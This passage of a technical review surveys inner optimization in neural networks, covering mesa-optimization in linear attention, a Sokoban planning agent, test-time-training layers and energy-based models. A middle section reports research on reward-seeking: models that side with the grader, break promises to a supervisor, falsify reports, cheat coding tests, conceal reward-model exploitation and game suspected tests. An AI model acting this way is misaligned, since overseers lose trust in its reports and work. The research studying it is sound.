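In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied when training must produce this algorithm. They analyzed one layer of linear attention trained on noiseless sequences x(t+1) = Wx(t), where W is diagonal and multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of magnitude 1. The layer's weights start in a simple diagonal pattern and are trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The paper proves that the trained layer performs one gradient step on the least-squares loss if the first item of each sequence meets a condition on its moments. The condition holds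 when the item's coordinates are independent with mean zero and finite moments, for example when they are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

The same paper proves that with normally distributed starting values, the resulting optimizer can't recover W. A short calculation suggests why. In a long sequence, the layer's prediction for a coordinate is the correct value multiplied by c·a², where a is that coordinate's starting value and c is a single trained constant. If every coordinate starts at 1 or −1, then c = 1 makes all the predictions correct. Normally distributed starting values vary in size, so no single c works for all of them. The best compromise is c = 0.2, which makes the prediction for a coordinate that starts at 1 only a fifth of the correct value. Someone who correctly identified the inner loss and assumed that the network minimised it would be badly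 wrong about the network's predictions.

When the condition on the first item fails, training generally doesn't produce plain gradient descent on this loss unless one also restricts the form of the weights. So even in a one-layer network, the inner algorithm depends on the statistics of the training data.

### Ordinary language models

Language models train on text, which is much less uniform than these sequences. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some weights make a transformer do gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They argue that earlier studies had supported only the first claim, in part because they trained networks directly on prompts full of example pairs. The experiments on next-item prediction partly address this objection, but each of those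 networks still trained on only one narrow family of sequences.

Some of their other objections concern the weights. At the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, the key and query matrices in the theoretical construction would be more than 99.99 percent zeros, while LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the coordinates of a linear-attention network's activations would fill its matrices with nonzero entries without changing what it computes, so this difference isn't decisive. They also observe that another model, GPT-J, kept roughly the same ability to learn in context during a stretch of training while its weights kept changing, which a single special setting of the weights can't explain.

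A further objection is that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples, whereas the gradient of a summed loss doesn't. When Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples into LLaMA's prompt in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning with gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent or Adam. But this doesn't rule out an inner least-squares loss, because such a loss can also depend on order. For the networks that also fitted a map from y₁ to x₂, shuffling the examples changes which pairs are fitted and therefore changes the loss.

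In the most direct comparison, Shen and colleagues used the same one to eight examples as a prompt and as fine-tuning data. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate on most tasks. On news classification, it reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and 69 percent with 512.

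These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, but weaker evidence against an inner loss over a small set of internal features. The team also tried fine-tuning a single value matrix, but searching every subset of parameters would have taken too much computation. They conclude that the equivalence between prompting and fine-tuning is still an open hypothesis.

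### Context as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a more general approach that applies to any prompt. In a transformer block, the output of attention goes into a small feedforward network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the current token alone, and let a′ be its output when the context is present. The feedforward network then receives Wa′. It would receive the same thing without the context if W changed by

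ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a). For example, let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2). Then ΔW has a 2 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, and (W + ΔW)a = (1, 2), as required. Of all the matrices that work, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. With similar updates for every layer, a ten-layer transformer gave the same outputs to a precision of about one in a million.

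As the context grows token by token, ΔW changes, and Dherin and colleagues write each change as a gradient step on a loss. Any sequence of updates can be written this way, as they point out, so the losses alone don't show that the network has an objective for each prompt. If a weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −2, the first move is a gradient step of size 1 on −5W and the second is one on 7W. Neither function has a minimum, and the two are unrelated. The same procedure would produce losses for a random walk. The theorem also holds for untrained networks with random weights.

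So the general result redescribes the computation without identifying an objective. Identifying one would require a function that stays the same from step to step and predicts something that wasn't used to construct it. In the special case of linear attention with suitably chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues recover the least-squares loss, as in the derivation above.

Their experiments go a little further by comparing the implicit updates in a softmax-attention transformer trained on linear regression with real fine-tuning of the same weights on the same examples. Both lowered the test error in similar ways, and the updates pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the implicit updates track the regression loss, though again in a network trained on regression.

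This still differs from ordinary learning because ΔW depends on the current token through a, so each query about the same prompt has its own updated weights. In a one-layer model, the team could approximate these with a single update fitted to as many as 100 queries, and the approximation also worked for new queries. In that small case, a prompt therefore has something like one learned state, although the exact formula doesn't provide it.

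### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Squared error on a prompt is a fairly harmless objective. Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned about agents that search for plans. Researchers have traced much of the planning in one small agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent receives −0.1 for each step, +1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off one, and +10 for finishing the level.

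The network comes from work by Arthur Guez and colleagues in 2019. It has 1.29 million parameters and three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. Nobody built a planner into it, but they found that it solved more levels when it ran for a few extra steps before its first move, and they took this as a sign of planning.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan (a sequence of future actions) from searching for one by comparing candidates. They trained probes to read future moves from the hidden state. The best probe predicted which direction a box would leave each square, with over 90 percent accuracy up to 50 steps ahead.

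Reading a plan doesn't prove that the agent uses it, so they also edited the hidden state until the probe predicted another direction. The box then went the new way 49.3 percent of the time on average. The figure was 82.5 percent when they counted a success in any direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. In most cases, once they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed it. Thomas Bush and colleagues found a similar plan at about the same time, using simpler levels, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They suggested that the network searches forward from boxes and backward from targets.

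In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues did not find an objective in the network. Their probe for the value of each plan failed, and they found no sign that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for comparing them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, as they define it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) largely replaced the probes with direct inspection of the network, and found that individual channels of the hidden state contain the plan. Each channel is a grid that matches the board. A high value at a square means that a box there, or in some channels the player, will move in that channel's direction. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing a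 random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

The weights between these channels show how the plan grows:

- Weights from the input start short path segments next to boxes and targets.
- Further weights extend each segment by a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
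- Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The team tested the competition by removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active. When the team also made the path-extending weights 1.4 times larger, the agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards, could solve a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks trained from different random starts had the same kinds of weights.

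Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values in the path channels also act as a learned value function, since they rise near targets, fall near obstacles and determine which path is selected. They therefore call the agent a mesa-optimizer. They note that its criterion differs from the reward, because path values don't decline with length even though every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent still tends to take short paths, but only because a short path connects a box to a target in fewer updates and is selected before a longer one is complete. The team used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

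Whether this counts as finding an objective depends on how explicit an objective has to be. The network does compare alternatives using a number, as the 2019 definition requires. But the same number also encodes which way the box will go, and the competition has a built-in bias towards some directions. The preference for short paths comes from the speed at which paths grow, not from the number. An inspector who took the path values for the whole objective would wrongly conclude that the agent had no preference for shorter routes. This may also explain why the earlier probe for plan value failed. A more direct test of the goal would be to edit the channels that mark the targets and see whether the agent plans a route to a target that isn't there.

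### Inferring a criterion from behaviour

The Sokoban network is small, and its hidden state has the same layout as the board. Large language models have neither advantage, so researchers also try to infer what they are optimizing from what they do. As in the red-door mazes, two criteria can produce the same behaviour: here, doing what the developers intend and doing whatever the grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores outputs during training.)

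Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, in which the grader rewards one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is a feature of the code, the measure is

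gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f and the other party opposes it) − (rate of f when the grader opposes f and the other party prefers it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The second party is needed because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake. The team uses fine-tuning rather than prompting because a model may disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

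To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap harder to trust than a change between two versions of a model.

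They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Their main result was that the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps for pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little.

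They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can't finish the work without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

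In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained models to cheat on coding tests, and these models also followed the grader's preference more than the originals did. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

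These experiments show more than a record of ordinary behaviour could, because the team changed one belief and observed the effect. But the results are still consistent with several accounts of the inner criterion. The method compares only the parties that the researchers name, so some other standard could influence the model more than any of them. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended belief. The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

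A simple habit of doing whatever graders reward would produce the same gap as a search. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that their risks differ.

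Evidence from inside a model can narrow down its possible objectives. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This links the representation to the behaviour but does not explain why the model attends to the grader. Researchers can also practise on models whose objective they know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a model that four teams had investigated in an auditing exercise. Like the original, it exploits flaws in its reward model and conceals this.

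Further behavioural tests could separate some of the remaining accounts. A model that wants approval only as a means has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect it, so in that situation it should behave differently from a model that wants approval for its own sake. But the test works only if the model believes the grader can't affect it, and models can pay close attention to signs of grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (the shorter account by Højmark and colleagues) and the full paper give examples. When asked for a random odd number, one checkpoint noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Others recognised a choice between the user and the grader as a test and chose the user, in one case explicitly because graders would reward that.

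## Whether a written inner objective describes what a layer does

When a transformer learns to take gradient steps on its own, researchers have to infer the loss from its weights and mistakes. In a test-time-training layer, the designers write the inner loss into the code, so researchers can test more directly whether it describes what the layer does. They can run the inner optimization for longer, reverse it or remove part of it, and see whether the model gets worse at its task.

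### A small model inside the layer

A network that processes text one token at a time has to store what came before. Standard attention keeps a list of keys and values that grows with the text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed storing the text in the weights W of a small model f, whose size stays fixed. As in attention, each token has a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer takes a gradient step on

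ℓ(W) = ‖f(k) − v‖²

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

and then outputs f(q). The weights W are temporary and start afresh with every text. On the usual interpretation, the gradient step stores the pair (k, v) and the query retrieves something from storage.

Suppose f(k) = Wk, where W is a single weight that starts at 0, with k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.1. The gradient is −4, so W becomes 0.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. A query of 1 now returns 0.4, and further steps on the same pair would bring the output closer to 2.

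As in the energy-based designs, people wrote only the form of the inner loss ℓ. The matrices that produce the keys, values and queries are trained with the rest of the network to predict the next token, which Sun and colleagues describe as selecting an inner task from a family. In a network of 125 million parameters, one step lowered ℓ on average, though never to zero. This doesn't tell us whether a low loss makes the layer useful. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) argues that matching keys to values from the same token mostly encourages memorizing that token, and replaces the target with one that contains information about the next token.

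### Running the inner loop longer, and backwards

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested the storage interpretation on two existing designs. They used LaCT for language modelling and for rendering a scene from new viewpoints, and ViTTT for classifying images. Both replace the squared error with a dot-product loss, −⟨f(k), v⟩, which is low when f(k) is long and points in the same direction as v.

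Liu and colleagues first gave trained LaCT models extra inner steps for each update. The inner loss fell, but the models got worse at both tasks. They attribute the decline to the other weights having adapted to the number of steps used in training. The planner in a Universal Planning Network, by contrast, had improved when it ran for four times as many steps as in training.

The dot-product loss may also be a poor measure of how well the layer has stored a value. In the one-weight example, W = 2 returns the right value, and the loss is −4. Another update with step size 0.1 moves W to 2.2 and lowers the loss to −4.4, although the returned value is now wrong. LaCT rescales its weights after each update to stop them from growing without limit, but even then a lower dot-product loss needn't mean a closer match.

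Liu and colleagues then reversed the inner loop, so that each step raised the stated loss, and retrained the models from scratch. Compared with the original, perplexity improved from 16.43 to 16.19 (lower is better), and image classification accuracy rose from 79.34 to 79.61 percent. The rendered views were slightly worse, falling from 25.94 to 25.85 decibels. The paper gives one figure for each version, so differences this small may be noise, but reversing the objective clearly did no serious harm to performance.

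They also questioned the retrieval half of the interpretation. In a trained LaCT model, queries and keys had visibly different distributions, so the layer evaluated f on inputs unlike those it had just fitted. Replacing the query with the key changed performance little, giving a perplexity of 16.18 and an accuracy of 79.18 percent. A memory can still return something useful when the current key resembles an earlier one, so this result is weaker evidence against retrieval than it may seem.

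### The layer rewritten as linear attention

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theorem that applies when the last layer of f is linear and has no bias. Write f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is the last weight matrix and φ stands for all the earlier layers. For any inner loss L, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to W as (∂L/∂f)φ(k)ᵀ. One step of size η therefore changes W to

W′ = W + g φ(k)ᵀ, with g = −η ∂L/∂f

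evaluated at f(k). The step may also change the earlier layers from φ to φ′. The output for the query is then

W′φ′(q) = Wφ′(q) + g (φ(k)·φ′(q))

The last term has the form of linear attention, with φ(k) as the key, φ′(q) as the query and g as the value. After many tokens, the output contains a sum of such terms. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for inner loops with momentum. For the dot-product loss, g is ηv. Gradient ascent changes it to −ηv, and the trained weights around the layer can compensate for the change in sign.

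The theorem holds for any differentiable loss, so it doesn't show that the inner objective is irrelevant. With the loss ½‖f(k) − v‖², for example, g is η(v − f(k)), so the layer attends to the errors of its memory. Attention and gradient descent are both correct descriptions of the layer.

The rewriting also works in the other direction. Gated linear attention updates a matrix Φ by the formula Φ ← γΦ + βvkᵀ, where γ controls forgetting and β the strength of the new entry. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, show that this is one gradient step of size β on

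−vᵀΦk + ((1 − γ)/2β)‖Φ‖²

This loss, like those Dherin and colleagues derived from a prompt's weight updates, changes from token to token and adds no new predictions.

The simplification experiments are better evidence that the storage interpretation misleads designers. Liu and colleagues removed LaCT's refinements one at a time until only standard linear attention remained. Updating only the last layer of f improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Removing everything else raised it to 16.80, and most of that increase came from the final change, which removed the step that orthogonalizes the gradient. Image accuracy ended slightly higher than it began, at 79.54 percent. Designers had added several of these refinements to make the layer store pairs more faithfully, but most of them contributed little.

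The nonlinear part φ matters more in some settings. In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the softmax attention in a trained image classifier and kept its other weights frozen. Plain linear attention scored 3.71, while test-time-training layers with two or more inner layers scored about 66 to 67, against 72.05 for the original. The difference was partly because plain linear attention had no new parameters to train. With small trained projections, it scored 24.39. The gap shrank when Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, with plain linear attention scoring 63.30 and the best test-time-training version 69.25. These results favour a flexible inner model, but they don't test whether lowering the inner loss is why it helps.

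### What a change of sign can show

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, argues that the retraining result shows less than it seems to. With the dot-product loss, every model that uses ascent has a counterpart that uses descent and gives exactly the same outputs. The counterpart has the opposite sign on its starting matrix W and on the matrix P through which the rest of the network receives the layer's output.

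In the one-weight example with W starting at 0, descent on the dot-product loss moves W to 0.2 and ascent moves it to −0.2. If P is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, both give the same answer to every query. In larger models, the gradient for W doesn't contain W, so flipping the sign of W doesn't change that gradient. The gradient for the earlier layers is proportional to W, so its sign flips, which cancels the switch from ascent to descent. The two models then have opposite W and identical φ at every step. The proof requires a final layer without a bias, and any extra operations in the optimizer must preserve the change of sign.

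Because such twins exist, we would expect similar scores after retraining whether or not the layer works as a memory. But the twins also show why the stated loss is a poor guide to what the layer does, since they compute the same function of the text even though one lowers the loss written in its code and the other raises it.

Hu also inspected the code and found that ViTTT's ascent option reverses only one of the layer's two branches. The other branch, a convolution, still uses descent, so the image result tests a partial reversal.

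The symmetry doesn't extend to squared error. For a linear f and the loss ½‖Wk − v‖², a descent step adds

ηvkᵀ − η(Wk)kᵀ

The dot-product loss gives only the first term. The squared-error loss also gives the second, which subtracts part of what the memory already returns for k, so a new value can replace an old one. Suppose the memory holds 2 under the key 1, and the value 5 arrives for the same key. With η = 1, the dot-product step adds 5, and the memory returns 7. The squared-error step adds 5 and subtracts 2, so the memory returns 5.

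Gradient ascent reverses both terms. Flipping the sign of the values corrects the first term but not the second, so each step amplifies the old answer instead of shrinking it. With unit keys and a step of 0.35, descent multiplies the old answer by 0.65 and ascent by 1.35. Hu retrained a small classifier under both rules with these settings. It had to learn eight classes from 12 labelled examples at a time, and its accuracy over three random seeds averaged 79.47 percent with descent and 70.38 percent with ascent. The direction of the inner loop mattered here, though ascent still scored far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

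### Interventions on trained weights

Hu also changed the inner loop of TTT-Linear, one of the original designs by Sun and colleagues, in published models while keeping their other weights fixed. The models processed about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Reversing the gradient in the 760-million-parameter model raised perplexity from 12.77 to 2,595.69. Turning off the inner updates raised it to 54.18, so the model depends on them. The reversal did even more damage because the surrounding weights had been trained with descent and could not adapt. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could have learned to use ascent.

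| Model | Inner loss | Other weights | Measure | Descent | Ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, language | Dot product | Retrained | Perplexity | 16.43 | 16.19 |
| LaCT, new views | Dot product | Retrained | Decibels | 25.94 | 25.85 |
| ViTTT, images | Dot product | Retrained | Accuracy | 79.34% | 79.61% |
| Small classifier | Squared error | Retrained | Accuracy | 79.47% | 70.38% |
| TTT-Linear, 760 million parameters | Squared error after normalization | Fixed | Perplexity | 12.77 | 2,595.69 |
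| TTT-Linear, 1.3 billion parameters | Squared error after normalization | Fixed | Perplexity | 11.34 | 1,530.27 |

No one has yet retrained a large squared-error model with ascent. Until someone does, the dot-product results shouldn't be generalized to all test-time-training layers, and the huge increases in the last two rows shouldn't count as evidence that descent is necessary.

In a gentler intervention, Hu removed only the part of the gradient that comes from the memory's current prediction, then rescaled the rest to the original size. Perplexity rose by 2.8 percent in the smaller model and 2.9 percent in the larger one. By this measure, the error-correcting part of the objective contributes little. But the test used a single novel, which may have been in the training data, and it didn't require the models to revise a fact they had already stored.

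The normalization also complicates the result. TTT-Linear normalizes the prediction before comparing it with the target. If y is the normalized prediction and v the target,

‖y − v‖² = ‖y‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨y, v⟩

At the initial settings, normalization gives y an almost constant length. The first two terms then hardly change with W, so lowering the squared error amounts to raising a dot product. Hu proves that the prediction's contribution to the gradient is almost zero at those settings. Training later gives the components of y unequal scales, which restores some of that contribution. In three trained models, its size averaged 0.25 to 0.32 of that of the whole gradient. An engineer who assumed from the squared error in the code that the layer corrects its errors would have been wrong at the start of training and only partly right at the end.

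Removing this contribution leaves some dependence on what the memory holds, because the normalization depends on W. An earlier ablation suggests that this dependence is useful. Sun and colleagues first trained a model that computed all its inner gradients at the starting weights, so no step could respond to what earlier tokens had stored. When they updated the weights used for the gradients every 16 tokens, perplexity fell from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any of their changes. The updates may therefore help because they respond to the memory's contents, rather than because they minimize the stated loss.

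### Solving the inner problem completely

The layers so far take one gradient step, or a few, and move on. In MesaNet, the objective defines the output. For each token, the layer uses the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ cⱼ‖vⱼ − Φkⱼ‖² + a penalty on the size of Φ

where the sum runs over all tokens so far and cⱼ is smaller for tokens the layer has partly forgotten. The solution is Φ = G(H + Λ)⁻¹, where G = Σ cⱼvⱼkⱼᵀ, H = Σ cⱼkⱼkⱼᵀ, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of trained penalty strengths. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with no forgetting and Λ = 1. Then G = 10, H = 5 and Φ = 10/6, so a query of 3 returns 5. Without the penalty it would return 6, the exact answer.

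The program uses an iterative solver, the conjugate gradient method, to find q\* = (H + Λ)⁻¹q rather than computing Φ directly. The layer then outputs Gq\*. This is gated linear attention with an altered query, so the layer can also be rewritten as attention. But here the objective affects the output, because it determines q\*. A designer also couldn't maximize the squared error instead of minimizing it, because it has no maximum.

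Solving the problem more accurately also improves predictions. When von Oswald and colleagues reduced the number of solver steps in a trained MesaNet, its predictions got worse, especially late in a text. A mismatch with training could explain this, as it could with LaCT. However, models trained with fewer steps also had slightly higher losses, and those trained with only 5 had clearly higher losses. If the solver stops once its error is small enough, the model performs as well as it does with the usual 30 steps, while using about 9 on average.

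The solver steps improve perplexity only modestly. Among billion-parameter models with the same surrounding architecture, MesaNet reached a perplexity of 10.83 on held-out text. Gated linear attention, which is roughly MesaNet without the solver steps, reached 10.99, and DeltaNet, which takes one squared-error gradient step per token, reached 11.01.

A MesaNet layer computes what its written objective describes, to within the solver's tolerance, but that objective doesn't fully describe the layer's purpose in the network. Training on next-token prediction still determines the keys, the values, the forgetting and Λ, and so which regression problem each part of the layer solves. Von Oswald and colleagues connect this to mesa-optimization, because training discovers the inner objectives even though people wrote the solver. They found that these problems differ widely within a single layer, with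 some getting harder to solve as the text gets longer and others staying easy.

Training could also make Λ so large that minimizing the objective involves almost no fitting to the data. With Λ = 50 in the example, Φ is 10/55 and the query of 3 returns about 0.55. This is still the exact minimum, but the penalty outweighs the data. For a very large Λ, the output approaches Gq divided by Λ, which is ordinary linear attention with a different scale. Von Oswald and colleagues forced a small MesaNet into this state so that it could learn to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and they call the solution "rather a bug than a feature". The code is the same whether or not a trained MesaNet layer is fitting its data, so an inspector would have to compare Λ with H on actual text to find out.

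## What an explicit objective costs in performance

Engineers often expect a model with an explicit objective to perform worse than one without. A network that outputs its update directly can learn almost any smooth rule, but if the update must be the gradient of an objective, its Jacobian has to be symmetric. This constraint rules out some updates that might have worked better.

An unconstrained linear update u = Mx in n dimensions has n² adjustable entries. If u has to be the gradient of an objective, M has to be symmetric, which leaves n(n + 1)/2. With n = 100, this is 5,050 entries instead of 10,000.

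Restricting a model's updates to gradients of an energy matters less when only the final answer has to be right, as in a puzzle solver. If y(x) is the solution of puzzle x, one gradient step of size 1 on the energy ½‖z − y(x)‖² moves any draft z to y(x). A solver restricted to gradients can therefore reach every answer in principle, though training may not find such an energy. Some image generators instead learn to reproduce a prescribed update at every point, and they lose accuracy wherever that update isn't a gradient.

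### Tied weights and second derivatives

Making a transformer block the gradient of an energy removes some of its free weights. An ordinary attention layer uses one set of matrices to decide which tokens to attend to and another to decide what to copy from them. In NRGPT, the energy-based language model of Dehmamy and colleagues, the first set determines the second, up to a scale for each attention head and the rate matrix η. The feedforward part must reuse its input matrix, transposed and multiplied by η, as its output matrix. All layers share the same weights because each layer is another step on the same energy.

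The other cost arises in training. Take a one-number state z, a single weight θ and the energy E = ½θz². A descent step gives

z′ = z − α ∂E/∂z = z − αθz

Training θ requires ∂z′/∂θ = −αz, which is −α times the second derivative of E with respect to z and θ. In a large network, computing this means backpropagating through a computation that already contains backpropagation, whereas a free update needs only the outer pass.

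Designers can shorten the calculation by differentiating through only the last step. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (2022), which descends a learned energy over draft answers, did this and kept good accuracy. Second derivatives are still slow to compute, and they can make training unstable. *Energy-Based Reasoners*, which describes a puzzle solver that descends a learned energy, uses custom GPU code to compute them and reports that limiting the size of the training gradients helped.

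### Free updates and energies in image generation

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Their networks usually directly estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability. Around 2020, these unconstrained networks seemed to work better than networks that computed the score by differentiating an energy. Salimans and Ho (2021), in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, compared the two using similar network structures and found that the energy versions could do just as well.

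*Memory in Plain Sight* (2023) gives the form of their energy. If f(x) is the network's output for the noisy image x and σ is a scale set by the noise level, then

E(x) = ‖x − f(x)‖² / 2σ

−∇E(x) = −(x − f(x))/σ + J(x)ᵀ(x − f(x))/σ

where J is the Jacobian of f. The first term is the ordinary diffusion update, and the second makes the sum an exact gradient. Regularization by denoising had gone wrong by leaving out a Jacobian term of this kind.

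Theory helps explain why the constraint reduced performance so little. A diffusion network receives the noise level as an input, and the ideal update at each level is the score, which is already a gradient. A perfectly trained energy model therefore performs as well as an unconstrained one.

This changes when the network isn't given the noise level. *Equilibrium Matching* (Wang and Du, 2025) trained a network to use one fixed field of updates for all levels. Because a given image could have come from several noise levels, the best update is an average of the updates for each level, weighted by how likely that level is. These weights vary between images, which can make the average's Jacobian asymmetric even when the update for each level is a gradient. Suppose the update is (1, 0) everywhere at one level and zero at another, so both are gradients. If the first level has probability y at the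 point (x, y), with y between 0 and 1, the average is (y, 0). Its off-diagonal derivatives are 1 and 0, so it has no potential.

*Give Me a Brake!* (Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara, 2026) tests how much an explicit objective reduces performance. It compares the free field with an energy gradient and with a third version, m(x)∇E(x), in which the network also learns a positive number m for each image. Because m varies, this product can have an asymmetric Jacobian, but a small enough step against it still lowers E. The table reports FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better).

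| Images | Free update | Energy gradient | Energy gradient times m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, smaller model | 59.00 | 60.18 | 46.07 |
| ImageNet, larger model | 33.22 | 44.93 | 34.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.85 | 8.20 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.70 | 11.43 | 7.37 |

The plain energy gradient was worst in every row, though only slightly worse than the free update in the first. Each training iteration of the energy versions also took about three times as long. Querol and colleagues attribute the gap in quality to the symmetry constraint, which probably explains part of it, but the sampler matters too. Varying the sampler's step size changed the plain energy's FID on ImageNet by more than 40 points, but changed the other versions' FID by about 2 or less. A better step size might have closed some of the gap. Each figure comes from a single training run.

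Adding m recovered much of the lost quality, but the resulting energy gives limited information about the images. As the sampler approached realistic images, m fell from about 1.5 to 0.015 while the energy's own gradient stayed large. The images stopped changing because m was small, even though they had not reached a minimum of E. When Querol and colleagues removed m from the smaller trained ImageNet model, the sampler went past the realistic images and FID rose from 46.1 to 149.3. On average, E was also close to chance at distinguishing the kind of photograph used in training from three other kinds of image. For one network, m was much better at this than E.

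### Looped solvers and Energy-Based Reasoners

Puzzles allow a closer comparison because researchers have built many small puzzle solvers with free updates. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) keeps two hidden states, one as a scratchpad and one for the current solution, and updates them by running the same layers repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does the same with a much smaller network. Both are looped models that use a separate trained output to decide when to stop, and neither model's updates have to lower any function.

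An Energy-Based Reasoner uses nearly the same network as TRM but turns its output into an energy. It solves a puzzle as follows:

- It starts from a random hidden vector for each cell of the puzzle.
- A two-block transformer reads these vectors together with the puzzle and produces one number per cell, and the energy is the sum of these numbers.
- Each step adds a little noise to the vectors, subtracts a multiple of the energy's gradient and rescales the result to a fixed length.
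- On Sudoku, the solver stops once the gradient is small, and a linear layer then reads the answer from the hidden vectors.
- It can repeat this from several random starts and keep the answer with the lowest energy.

One training loss scores the answers decoded from the last seven steps of each stretch of descent. A second encourages the hidden state to settle when the answer is right and keep moving when it is wrong.

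To isolate the effect of the energy, the team replaced the gradient step with a free update and kept the rest of the design. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard 9-by-9 puzzles, fell from 98.96 to 60.05 percent. This is good evidence that the energy helps within this design, but weaker evidence against free updates in general, because the rest of the design was built around an energy. TRM reached 87.4 percent with a free update and a larger network. Removing the loss that rewards settling reduced accuracy even more than removing the energy did, to 45.32 percent.

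*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (2022) also reports lower errors on six tasks for energy descent than for a recurrent network, a free iterative update and two other designs. The margins varied widely. On shortest paths, the error was 0.0274 against 0.1259 for the recurrent network, while on matrix inversion it was 0.0108 against 0.0109.

### CRAM's pairwise energy

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, went back to an energy from the 1980s. John Hopfield and David Tank had set its weights by hand to solve logic problems, and Hoover and colleagues learn the weights from solved puzzles instead. They call the system a Compact Reasoning Associative Memory (CRAM). Its energy scores the answer directly. If cell i holds the value aᵢ, then

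E = Σ Kᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ Bᵢ(aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of cells and the second over single cells. Each K is a table of costs for combinations of two values, and each B lists costs for one cell's values. When cells are undecided, probabilities replace the definite values and the energy gains an entropy term.

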